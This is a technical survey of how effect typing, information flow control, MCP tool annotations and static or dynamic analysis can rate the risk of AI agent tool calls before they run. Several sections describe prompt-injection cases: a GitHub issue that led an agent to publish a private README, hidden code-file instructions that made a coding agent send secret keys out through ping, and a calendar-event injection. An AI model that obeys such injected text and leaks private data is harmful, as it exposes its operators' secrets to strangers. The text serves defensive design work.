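# Using effect typing and information flow control to classify the risk of agent tool calls

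## Tool calls, effects and information flow: the background

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can read files, run shell commands, send messages and call web services. The model only produces text. When that text contains a *tool call*, which is a request to run a named operation with given arguments, the software carries it out. Most calls are harmless, but the same agent may list a directory and publish a customer's billing records within a minute, so anyone who runs agents needs a way to sort calls by risk before the software executes them.

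Two branches of computer science that predate language models by decades deal with much the same problem in ordinary programs. An *effect system* determines what a piece of code may do besides returning a value, such as writing a file, sending data or spending money. *Information flow control* attaches labels to data, carries them through a computation and checks them before the data goes anywhere. The strongest forms of both need the program's code. The methods carry over only partly to agents, because an agent's behaviour comes partly from a neural network and partly from services on other people's machines.

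### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement, in which the application sends the model a user's message and a list of tools, each with a schema for its arguments. The model replies either with an answer or with one or more structured requests, each containing a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the requested operations and sends the output back with the conversation so far. This repeats until the model replies without a request. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. It appends each tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one user message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

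After the model requests a tool call and before the call runs, ordinary code outside the model holds the tool's name and complete arguments. A *gate*, the component that allows a call, asks a person about it or denies it, belongs at that point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls the set of such points the action boundary. It argues that the gate should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown process, as a component that may request anything. The check then works whether a bad request comes from an attacker, a model's mistake or a misaligned goal.

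Some calls never pass that point. Anthropic runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, and those calls are usually visible to the application only after they have finished. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for servers to offer tools to agents, have to enforce their own limits.

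### A triage agent with four tools

Suppose a company has one public code repository and one private one. Strangers report bugs in the public repository by opening *issues*, which are posts with a title and a body. The company uses an agent to triage them, which means reading each new issue, looking for the cause and replying. The agent has four tools.

| Tool | What it does | Who is at the other end |
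| --- | --- | --- |
| `read_issue` | returns an issue's title and body | anyone may have written the text |
| `read_file` | returns a file from the private repository | only the company's engineers may read it |
| `run_command` | runs a shell command on the agent's machine | depends on the command |
| `post_comment` | publishes text under the issue | anyone can read it |

In an ordinary case, a user reports a crash. The agent reads the issue, reads the relevant source file, runs a test and posts the comment "Thanks, we can reproduce this."

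Suppose the body of a stranger's issue contains an instruction to copy a private file into the reply, and the model follows it. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction. It works because the operator's instructions and the stranger's issue reach the model as a single stream of tokens. Developers have tried marking the untrusted part with delimiters, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them.

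*GitLost*, a July 2026 report by Levi from Noma Security, shows that this attack works in practice. Levi tested an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows that had almost exactly these powers: it read an issue's title and body, could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and replied with a public comment. Levi opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent posted a private repository's README file in a public comment, despite GitHub's guardrails meant to prevent this. The attacker needed no credentials. More than a year earlier, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) had demonstrated a similar leak through GitHub's MCP server. In a commentary on that finding, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the combination that made it possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions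 and a way to send information out. The triage agent has all three, through `read_file`, `read_issue` and `post_comment`.

GitHub (2025) acknowledged that public issues and comments can carry such instructions, and began scanning the contents of MCP tool calls on public repositories for credentials. This stops a leaked password but not a leaked private README, which has no distinctive format for a scanner to match and shouldn't be published only because it came from a private repository.

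### Four questions about a call

In the bad run, the triage agent had permission for every call it made. It is allowed to read the private repository and to comment on issues. Access control determines whether an agent can use a resource, but not what happens to the data afterwards. Classifying the calls in that run requires answering four separate questions about each one: what it can change, what data it sends out, whose text influenced it, and whether anyone can undo it.

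Effect systems deal with change by producing an *effect set*, a list of the effects that a tool or piece of code may have. The set for `read_file` contains a read and no changes, while the set for `post_comment` contains a write to a public page. The set for `run_command` depends almost entirely on the argument.

But two calls to `post_comment` have the same effect set even if one posts a thank-you and the other posts a private file. Information flow control distinguishes them by the data they send. When `read_file` returns the file's contents, they are given a *label* that records who may read them, and that label is compared with the comment's audience. The point where such data enters is a *source*, and the operation where it could do harm is a *sink*. Designers have to decide what counts as a sink. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which presents a design against privacy leaks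 from agents, counts every destination except the agent itself and the person the data concerns.

Labels can also record whether a source is trusted, which is how flow control handles influence. The text of an issue gets an untrusted label, and so does whatever the model writes after reading it. Programmers call such data *tainted*, and *taint tracking* means following it from its source to the operations where it could do harm. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, traces the two uses of labels to two classic security models, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) turns each use into a rule for tool calls. Under "permitted flow", data may go out only if every recipient has the right to read it. Under "trusted action", a call may run only if the model's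 context contained no untrusted text when it chose the call.

An agent can leak data without any attacker influencing it. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security vendor Glow, found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories, and no attacker had put them there. Developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots to their changes for reviewers. GitHub's image upload works in a browser, but the agents worked from a command line, so they put the images in public repositories. A check on influence alone would have allowed those uploads, since the instructions came from the agents' own users. Influence can also cause harm without a leak, such as when instructions in an issue lead the triage agent to delete a directory.

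Whether anyone can undo a call depends on facts outside the call. Deleting a file is the same effect whether or not a backup exists. A person can delete a public comment but not the copies readers have made, so Glow advised affected companies to remove the images everywhere and to ask anyone holding a copy to do the same. Neither effect sets nor labels settle the question alone, but both help, because a call that changes nothing needs no undoing and a leak of already public text needs no recall.

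### Where the ideas come from

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave each object in a computer system a security class and defined which classes may flow into which. Under a few mild assumptions the classes form a *lattice*, an ordered set in which any two members have a least member above both, so a value computed from a medical record and a financial record has a definite class. Denning also saw that information can flow through an instruction even when it doesn't run. If a program sets *b* to 0 only when *a* is 0, then *b* reveals something about *a* either way. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a goal for secure systems that they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if removing all the first group's commands from the history does not change what the second group sees. For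 the triage agent, the analogous test would be to remove the call that read the private file and check whether the public comment stays the same. Effect systems were first developed for parallel computing, not security. Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, proposed giving every expression in a program an effect as well as a type, to find out which expressions a parallel computer could evaluate at the same time and which had to wait for one another. Lucassen and Gifford (1988), in *Polymorphic Effect Systems*, brought the idea to the main conference on programming languages.

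### What an analysis can establish before the call runs

*Dynamic analysis* observes a program while it runs. It can be exact about that run, and it gives no information about the others. *Static analysis* works out a program's possible behaviour without running it, which suits a gate that has to act beforehand. Suppose the triage agent writes this script and asks to run it:

```
text = read_issue(42)
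if "crash" in text:
    post_comment(42, read_file("notes.md"))
```

Whether the script publishes a private file depends on what a stranger wrote in the issue. A static analyser cannot determine this from the code alone, so it has to report all three possible effects: reading an issue, reading a private file and publishing a comment. If the issue does not mention a crash, the script only reads the issue.

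A cleverer analyser might at least determine whether *some* input leads to a comment. In general it cannot. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that every interesting question about the input and output of programs is undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly for all programs. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, a textbook, show how easily any special case follows, and their argument adapts to effects in two lines:

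```
simulate(p)
post_comment(42, "done")
```

Here `p` is any program, and `simulate` runs it step by step without touching the outside world. The script posts the comment if and only if `p` finishes. An analyser that could always tell whether a script posts a comment could therefore also tell, for every `p`, whether `p` finishes. That is the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1937 that no program solves it. Admitting only scripts that are certain to finish does not help, since Møller and Schwartzbach prove that no analyser can decide whether such a program may fail.

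Short programs without loops can be nearly as hard to analyze. The condition in the first script could instead test whether three whole numbers supplied by a user have cubes that add up to 42. From 1954 until 2019 nobody knew whether such numbers existed, and finding them took over a million hours of computing.

An analysis can still err consistently in one direction. A *sound* analysis lists every effect or flow that can happen, but it may *over-approximate* by also listing some that cannot. If publishing a comment is not in a sound effect set, the gate can rely on the call not doing it. One wrong omission removes that guarantee. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code once required a person's approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but let `ping` run without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file got the agent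 to read secret keys and pass them to `ping`, which sent them out in the address lookup it makes before contacting a machine. In effect-system terms, the effect set for `ping` lacked an entry for sending data.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An analyser that lists every effect for every call is sound, but it is useless because the gate would stop every call. An analysis has higher *precision* when it lists fewer impossible effects, and most of the engineering goes into improving precision. Analysers for real languages often give up some soundness to get it, for instance where a Java program picks the method to call by name at run time. For a testing tool, "sound" usually means the opposite guarantee, that every reported error is genuine.

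When procedures can be passed around a program as values, a compiler cannot in general work out in advance which procedure calls which. Lucassen avoided part of the difficulty by having the programmer declare effects at certain points and the compiler check those declarations. The check is exact because it tests only whether the code obeys the effect rules, which count both branches of an `if` as possible. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a version of Rice's theorem for checking given claims as well as for discovering them, so declarations move the over-approximation into the rules without removing it.

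Labels also over-approximate, severely so with a language model. Nobody can yet trace which parts of a model's input shaped a given sentence of its output, so the safe default is to give the output the combined restrictions of everything the model has read. Once the triage agent has read both the issue and the private file, even "Thanks, we can reproduce this" counts as untrusted and private, and a strict gate would block it. Kolluri and colleagues report that gates of this general kind have cut agents' task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. They object to the comparison behind that figure because it requires the guarded agent to work entirely alone but assumes a person is there to approve every risky step the unguarded agent takes.

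## Choosing the effects and risk classes

Before working out an effect set, someone has to decide which effects can appear in it and which of them call for a different response. A gate whose vocabulary contains only "read" and "write" can't stop a call on the grounds that it publishes data. MCP comes with a small, ready-made vocabulary.

### MCP's four hints

A server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can attach *annotations* to each tool. Besides a display title, the annotations consist of four optional true-or-false hints, which have been in the protocol since March 2025. In a March 2026 blog post, MCP's maintainers paired each hint with a decision for the client, the application that runs the agent.

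| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the server omits it | What a client can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false | skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | true | show a warning first if true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | retry after a failure if true |
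| `openWorldHint` | the tool may interact with an open set of outside parties | true | check the output for untrusted content if true |

The defaults in the Model Context Protocol's schema are all pessimistic, so a tool without annotations counts as destructive, unsafe to repeat and open-world. The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only, which leaves ten distinct descriptions instead of sixteen. The schema gives web search as an example of an open-world tool and an agent's memory as an example of a closed one. The classification of tools between these two depends on the deployment, since "outside" may mean outside the machine or outside the company network.

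The hints miss some of the risks in the triage agent's tools. `post_comment` is not read-only, but it only adds content, so its `destructiveHint` is correctly false. A client that warned users only about destructive tools would let the agent publish the private README without a warning. `read_file` and a tool that reads public web pages are both read-only, and no hint records that `read_file` returns private data. `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish the danger of hostile text coming in from the danger of data going out. A web search tool can be correctly marked read-only and still send a secret to a stranger in the search query.

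### NIST's dimensions and a list of 33 consequences

In January 2025, about 140 experts discussed how to classify agents' tools at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, and its AI centre CAISI. They did not settle on one scheme. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, lists seven ways to sort tools: by function, access, risk, reliability, the form in which the model uses them, how easily people can monitor them, and how much discretion the agent has. Risk includes how severe the possible harms are, whether they last and whether they can be reversed.

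A program can often work out a tool's function and access from its code, but it can't work out severity because, as NIST points out, a taxonomy based on risk depends on the conditions of deployment. NIST also provides a small grid that combines access (read-only, constrained-write or full-write tools) with environment (trusted or untrusted). An agent that does research on the open web is read-only in an untrusted environment. The triage agent has a shell and reads strangers' issues, so it falls in the most exposed cell, full write access in an untrusted environment. The grid classifies whole systems, so the triage agent stays in that cell whether it is listing a directory or uploading one.

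In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a much finer scheme that sorts individual actions into a closed list of 33 *consequence classes*. Their company, Pheo, sells a gate that uses these classes. They derived the classes from the operations visible to the gate instead of designing a taxonomy first. Shell commands have a general class and special ones for running remote code, reading credentials and destroying data. File writes have separate classes for documentation, tests, boilerplate, business logic and dependencies. Other classes cover deployments, changes to access rights and clicks on a screen.

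Each class has a severity rank, and a command that matches several classes gets the most severe. Commands in the 13 classes ranked 75 or higher, which include remote code and credentials, never run unattended. Commands in the other 20 classes can "graduate" to running unattended after enough consecutive approvals. Taneja and Weber propose grouping these 20 classes by the failure rate an operator could tolerate: 10% for eight classes such as documentation and reads, 5% for five including ordinary shell commands, and 2% for seven including business logic. To be 95% confident of staying within those rates, the operator would need 29, 59 and 149 consecutive approvals respectively. The product uses ten for every class, which by their calculation is too few to rule out a failure rate of 25.9%.

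### Design choices

A gate needs separate risk classes only for calls it will handle differently. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to a proposal for additional MCP annotations because it was unclear how a client would behave differently on seeing them. By that test, the 33 classes reduce to four, one for each tolerance band and one for actions that always need a person. The longer list is still useful for describing actions, so it makes sense to have many effects and few risk classes. More classes help only if they divide the calls that occur in practice. When Taneja and Weber had an agent install 53 published skills (packages of instructions for agents), 145 of the gate's 170 decisions fell into the general shell class.

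Designers also have to choose whether effects describe operations on resources or consequences for the business. Writing to `docs/intro.md` and writing to `src/billing.py` are the same operation on different paths, and an analyser can report both the operation and the path. The consequences depend on facts about the company, such as which path holds billing logic. These facts can change while the tool stays the same, for example if the company starts publishing its `docs` folder as a website. It is easier to keep them in a table that the operator maintains and have the analyser report only operations and resources.

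MCP's hints are fixed for each tool, so they cannot distinguish one `run_command` call from another. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete. Its hints must mark it as destructive, so users see warnings even before harmless reads. Morrow proposes a new request, `tools/resolve`, in which the client sends the tool's name and intended arguments and receives hints for that particular call. The fixed hints would still describe the worst case. But the request sends the arguments to the server before the gate has decided whether to allow the call. If they contain a private file and the server belongs to someone else, the file has already leaked. A gate that examines the arguments on its own machine avoids this.

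The last choice is how to classify calls whose effects are unknown. MCP treats a missing hint as the worst case. In Taneja and Weber's scheme, a command that matches no pattern falls into the general shell class, which can graduate, so an unrecognised command may eventually run without anyone reviewing it. Their rule produces fewer prompts, but it relies on the list of dangerous patterns being complete.

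### From effects to risk

Let risk(*A*) be the risk class that a gate assigns to an effect set *A*. This function must be *monotone*, meaning that if *A* is contained in *B*, then risk(*A*) ≤ risk(*B*), so adding an effect never lowers the risk class. A sound analysis may list effects that cannot happen, and so report a set *B* that is larger than the true set *A*. Monotonicity guarantees that the class computed from *B* is at least as high as the true one.

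Adding an effect to a call's effect set should never lower its risk rating, but a gate's rules can easily break this by accident. Suppose a gate rates "delete" as high risk but "delete" together with "make a backup" as low. An effect set lists what a call *may* do, so a call that only sometimes makes a backup has both effects in its set and gets the low rating. One remedy is to replace the pair with two effects, "delete with a backup" and "delete without one". If the analyser can't determine which applies, it lists both, and the gate uses the higher risk rating.

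The simplest monotone function gives each effect a severity and takes the highest, so it can't rate two effects as dangerous together if each is harmless alone. A more flexible version gives severities to small sets of effects, called *patterns*, and takes the highest severity among the patterns contained in the effect set. Adding an effect never removes a pattern, so the result cannot fall. Any monotone function can be written this way, since a designer could make every possible set a pattern, but in practice a handful of patterns is enough.

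StackOne, which sells connectors between agents and business software, already computes MCP hints from declared effects. An action is read-only if all its effects are reads or searches, and destructive if any of them is a delete. Both rules are monotone, although authors can override the results by hand. Rules like the first one also hold for an empty list, so a tool whose author forgot to list its effects would pass as read-only. A tool whose effects are unknown should therefore get the full list of effects, with the empty list reserved for tools known to have none.

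Suppose the company running the triage agent chooses five effects and four risk classes:

| Pattern of effects | Class |
| --- | --- |
| `read-untrusted` (takes in text that strangers may have written) | low |
| `read-private` (takes in data that outsiders may not see) | low |
| `write-local` (adds or changes files on the agent's machine) | medium |
| `send-out` (passes data to outsiders) | medium |
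| `delete-local` (removes files from the agent's machine) | high |
| `read-private` and `send-out` | high |
| `read-untrusted`, `read-private` and `send-out` | critical |

The agent's tools then come out as follows:

| Call | Effect set | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read_issue(42)` | `read-untrusted` | low |
| `read_file("notes.md")` | `read-private` | low |
| `post_comment(42, ...)` | `send-out` | medium |
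| `run_command("rm -r build")` | `delete-local` | high |
| `run_command` with an unknown argument | all five | critical |

If the gate ignored arguments, it would class every shell command as critical, even one that only lists a directory. The classes are still rough when the gate takes arguments into account. For example, deleting a `build` directory counts as high risk, although a rebuild restores it. Taneja and Weber's classes have the same weakness.

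### Risk belongs to the session too

In the leak, the triage agent reads an issue, reads a private file and posts a comment. Rated separately, these calls are low, low and medium risk. The danger comes from their combination, the lethal trifecta. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking the route by which data leaves, but can't do so when users combine tools themselves. These routes are almost limitless, because a tool can leak data by loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. The MCP maintainers describe an attack in which hostile text arrived in a calendar event through one server and the attack was carried out through a separate tool for running code, which no annotation on the calendar tool could have predicted.

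A gate can keep a running set of the *read* effects so far, since whatever the model has read stays in its context. Before each call, the gate adds the call's own effects to that set and checks the result against the patterns. A more cautious gate could rate the whole session by the tools available at the start. But the triage agent has all three parts from the beginning, so every session would be rated critical, and the rating wouldn't distinguish between individual calls.

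| Step | Call | Read effects before the call | Class alone | Class in the session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `read_issue(42)` | none | low | low |
| 2 | `read_file("notes.md")` | `read-untrusted` | low | low |
| 3 | `post_comment(42, ...)` | `read-untrusted`, `read-private` | medium | critical |

The order of calls now matters. A harmless thank-you comment on the issue is rated medium if the agent posts it before opening the private file, but critical if it posts it afterward. The running set never shrinks, so by the end of a long session every outgoing message is treated as a possible leak.

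Other patterns besides the trifecta are worth having. The coding agents that put internal screenshots in public repositories had read nothing hostile, but a pattern pairing `read-private` with `send-out` would have caught them. Taneja and Weber describe an agent that downloads a script, makes it executable and runs it, which together amount to remote code execution even though none of the three commands does so alone. They also describe harms that their gate cannot detect, such as an agent having far more access to private data than its purpose requires, even though each action looks proportionate.

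### Hints that nobody can trust

All of this requires knowing what each tool does. A gate that relies only on the server's own hints can't reliably guard against a malicious server, which can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files. When the MCP maintainers were reviewing the original proposal for annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what a client could do with a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer answered that "clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers", even the display title. As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

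Hosmer's rule is stricter than it needs to be. If a server falsely labels its tool destructive, the user sees an unnecessary warning, but if it falsely labels the tool read-only, the user can lose files. If the risk function is monotone, a gate can safely use an untrusted server's hints to add effects, as long as it never uses them to remove any.

Clients already use the hints to reduce approval prompts. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex can approve a tool marked read-only without asking if the user has chosen a permissive setting. Vaughan adds that Codex's real security comes from its sandbox and its own rules, but the sandbox does not cover MCP tools. The MCP maintainers report that most clients treat installing a server as trusting it and make no finer distinction. They also report that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations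 as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than exist.

Several proposals would extend the vocabulary. The most relevant, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would mark a tool's *results* as private, sensitive or from an open-world source, and keep those marks attached as the agent uses the data. In April 2026 they became leaders of a group that reviews such ideas, but under the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* it can only make recommendations. The July 2026 specification left the four hints unchanged (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The next version is due on March 30, 2027, and none of the five priority areas in the November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) covers risk annotations for tools. Proposals outside those areas wait longer for review and are harder to get accepted, so the four hints will probably remain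 the standard for some time. Meanwhile, a company that runs both the servers and the client can record effects such as `read-private` in a tool's `_meta` field, which accepts custom keys, but off-the-shelf clients will ignore them.

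## Finding out what each tool does

A company can get a tool's effect set by accepting the author's declaration, by inferring the effects from the source code, or by running the tool and recording what happens. A declaration may list too many effects or too few. Sound inference lists every effect the tool can have, and usually some that it can't. A recording contains only effects that occurred, so it leaves out any that the test runs didn't trigger.

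### Accepting the author's declaration

A declaration takes the least work. Someone reads the tool's name, description, argument schema and any MCP hints, and writes down the effects they imply. This needs no access to the code, and it can cover facts that the code doesn't contain. For example, the source of `read_file` shows that it opens a file, but not that only the company's engineers may see the contents.

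But the descriptions of MCP tools are often inaccurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 pairs of descriptions and code from 2,214 Python servers. They write Φ for a tool's function and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, and they call a tool inconsistent when

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual)  or  Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed).

A tool's actual function has to match its claimed function exactly, but its actual effects only have to be among the claimed ones. A tool that declares a network request but never makes it passes the test for effects. This suits a gate, because an undeclared effect is more dangerous than an extra declared one.

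DCIChecker first collects the code behind each tool: its main function, the project's own functions that it calls, up to three calls deep, and any sensitive library calls, such as network requests. It then gives a language model the tool's description and code twice, asking once whether they are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it gives the model both sets of reasons in a third prompt and asks for a verdict. Asking both questions matters because the wording affects the model's answer. On 400 hand-labelled pairs of descriptions and code, the model found only 47% of the inconsistent tools with the first prompt alone. With the second alone, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure reached 96.00% precision (the share of alarms that were right) and 97.46% recall (the share of inconsistent tools found).

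The recall figure overstates how well DCIChecker would do on the full collection, because half of the 400 pairs were ones it had flagged, although it flags only about one described tool in nine. Of the 200 unflagged pairs, five were inconsistent. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools in the full collection, which would put its recall there closer to 83%.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description, the rate was 11.20%. About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the flagged tools.

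Many of these errors wouldn't cause a gate to underestimate a tool's effects. The largest group, 35.4%, is *overclaimed functions*, where the description includes something the code doesn't do. For example, a tool described as searching local files and cloud storage might search only local files. The agent may then fail at its task, but the declared effect set errs on the safe side by being too large. *Undeclared side effects* make up 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools, and make the declared effect set too small. One tool, described as saving generated code to a file, also made the file executable. Another, described as echoing a message, added a secret key to its reply.

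Overclaiming becomes dangerous when a tool's description includes a safeguard that the code lacks. Shi and colleagues found a tool for trading on an exchange that was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order directly. Another was described as converting PDFs locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. An operator can ignore a missing feature, but shouldn't lower a tool's risk class because of a safeguard that nobody has checked.

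A declaration is enough when the company wrote the tool and reviews the declaration with every code change. It may be the only option for a service whose code is unavailable. In most other cases, it is a starting point for the other two methods.

### Inferring effects from the source code

An analyser starts with a list of library functions whose effects somebody has already written down. Python's `open` can write a file, for example, and an HTTP library's `post` sends data. It then builds a *call graph*, which has a node for every function in the program and an edge from *f* to *g* wherever *f* may call *g*. A function's effect set consists of its direct effects and the effects of everything it may call:

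E(*f*) = direct(*f*) ∪ E(*g*₁) ∪ … ∪ E(*g*ₙ)

Here *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the functions that *f* may call. If functions call each other in a circle, the analyser recomputes their effect sets until the sets stop growing. This always ends because the vocabulary of effects is finite.

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, built such an analyser for tools written in Rust. They tested it on a `write_file` tool. The tool's description mentioned only writing a file, but they had added code that also sent the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. The analyser followed the calls down to Rust's standard library and reported both a file write and a network write.

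The analyser could not determine which file the tool would write, because the path arrives as an argument, so it had to treat the tool as able to write any file. When Adam and colleagues replayed three coding sessions, a gate that relied only on these effect sets blocked all the harmful variants but also the legitimate file writes in one session. They propose that the tool's developer wrap each effect in a small run-time check on the actual path or address. The analyser then verifies that the code has no unwrapped effects.

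### When the program picks the function at run time

Building the call graph is easy when every call names its function. With *dynamic dispatch*, the program chooses the function while it runs. MCP servers depend on this, since each request arrives as a message containing the name of a tool. Suppose one server provides two of the triage agent's tools:

```
handlers = {"read_issue": read_issue, "post_comment": post_comment}

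def call_tool(name, arguments):
    return handlers[name](arguments)
```

The last line calls one function or the other, depending on `name`. A sound analyser first finds the two functions that `handlers[name]` could be. It then computes their effect sets, which are `read-untrusted` for `read_issue` and `send-out` for `post_comment`. Since either function might run, it joins the two sets and gives `call_tool` both effects. This result is correct but not very useful, because it gives every tool on the server the effects of all the others.

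Suppose the server also loads plugins when it starts and adds their functions to `handlers`. The analyser can then no longer list every function that a call through `handlers` might run. An unknown function could do anything, so the analyser assigns all five effects in the company's vocabulary to it and to every function that may call it. This makes a tool critical even if only one call is unresolved.

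The first of these problems has a good solution. The analyser can examine `call_tool` once for each tool, with the name fixed. If `name` is `"read_issue"`, only one function can result, and the effect set shrinks to `read-untrusted`. But to do this, the analyser has to recognise how the server connects names to code, and developers do that in many ways. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, sorted 100 Python servers and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript servers by hand:

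| How the server connects tool names to code | Python | JavaScript/TypeScript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration attached directly to the function | 54 | 30 |
| Separate registration call | 1 | 14 |
| General handler that picks the tool by name | 13 | 44 |
| Other or mixed | 32 | 12 |

The analyser MCP-BiFlow recognises ten ways of publishing a tool and sixteen ways of dispatching a call. The dispatch methods include chains of `if` statements, tables like `handlers`, and code that builds a function's name from the tool's name. For each tool, MCP-BiFlow finds the function that implements it and the branch that leads to that function, and analyses only that path.

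MCP-BiFlow looks for vulnerabilities rather than computing complete effect sets. It follows data from a tool's arguments to dangerous operations, and from outside sources into the tool's output. It found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four other analysers found 11. Among the findings on real servers that Hou and colleagues had reviewed, the number confirmed fell from 424 to 287 when the step that connects names to code was switched off.

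MCP-BiFlow missed two JavaScript cases. In one, the code unpacked the arguments into variables with default values, and in the other, data passed through a function that the program handed to a loop. Hou and colleagues add that it can also fail on functions looked up by name and on handlers that the server creates while running. The 32 vulnerabilities had all been published before, so the score is weak evidence of how much MCP-BiFlow would miss in unexamined code.

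### Missing calls

An analyser described in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found 94% of the tools in 50 Python projects and all of those in 50 JavaScript or TypeScript projects. The gate can detect a tool that an analyser missed, because the server sends the client a list of its tools. The gate can then assign all five effects to that tool. It has no similar way to detect a call that the analyser missed inside a tool.

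Such gaps are common because many analysers leave out calls they can't resolve, whereas a sound analyser would assume such a call could do anything. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested this on two Python programs using call graphs from the code analyser Joern. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the graph had no path from the program's starting points to 123 functions, yet 113 of them ran in the tests. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran.

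Many of the missing calls went through functions, classes or objects that the program had stored or passed as values. Sublist3r, for instance, puts its search-engine classes in a list and then creates an object from each. Just as many were calls that Python makes automatically, such as when a program enters a `with` block or reads certain properties, so they aren't written explicitly in the source. One missing edge hides everything below it, and in asciinema, restoring four edges reconnected 50 of the 113 functions.

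The two programs aren't typical. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose them because Joern's graphs disagreed with ones drawn by hand. But they cite a broader comparison from *DyPyBench* (2024), a collection of runnable Python projects. In 39 of those projects, static call graphs contained only 49% of the calls that occurred at run time. Most of the missing calls were on Python's built-in types, and many of those don't matter for a gate. For example, adding an item to a list has no effect outside the program.

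An analyser could guess where its graph is incomplete. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested a rule that changes "not reachable" to "unknown" when there are warning signs, such as a function with a private name or very few edges nearby. In asciinema, the rule corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts, but none of the five that concerned security findings. A safer approach is for the analyser to report every call it can't resolve and assign it all five effects until a person examines the call and records what it does.

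DCIChecker does not follow calls into outside libraries, although 43% of the calls at its depth limit lead there. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a tool called `git_add` that passes a list of files to the library GitPython, which reads them. An analyser that stopped at the library would find no file access in the tool. Writing an effect set for each library function that the tools use would let the analyser account for what the libraries do.

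Inference is worth the effort when the gate will skip approval because an effect is absent, since neither an untrusted declaration nor test runs can establish that it is absent. Inference works best in languages like Rust, where types and strict encapsulation make calls easier to resolve. Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections in Python and JavaScript. The analysed code must also match the code that runs. Padilla (2026) warns in *Exposed by Design* that deployed servers can differ from their published versions because of outdated releases, wrappers and the operator's settings, so for a local tool, the company should analyse the installed copy.

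### Running the tool and recording what it does

Observation needs neither source code nor an honest author. *Specification mining* means working out a description of a program's behaviour from recordings of its runs. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, automated this for shell commands. Their system works in four steps, which the file-deleting command `rm` illustrates:

1. A language model reads the manual and lists the command's options and the type of each argument. For `rm`, it lists options such as `-r` and `-f` and says that the remaining arguments are paths.
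2. A generator combines up to four options with different arguments and file systems. The path given to `rm` may lead to a file, an empty directory, a directory with something in it, or nothing.
3. Caruca runs each combination in a sandbox and records the *system calls*, which are the program's requests to the operating system. It also compares the files before and after.
4. Fixed rules turn the recordings into a specification. Plain `rm` deletes a file but fails on a directory, while `rm -rf` deletes either and succeeds even if there is nothing to delete.

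The last three steps don't use the language model, so it can't invent an effect. It can still cause a gap, because an option it overlooks never gets tested. It described 116 of 120 commands without error.

Caruca's specifications were correct for 59 of the 60 commands that already had handwritten ones. It failed on `git`, which needs an existing repository, because the generator doesn't create repositories. "Correct" here means good enough for tools that speed up shell scripts or find bugs in them. By default Caruca records only file-related system calls, so it would not record the data that `ping` sends over the network. A company that cares about `send-out` would have to add network calls to the recording.

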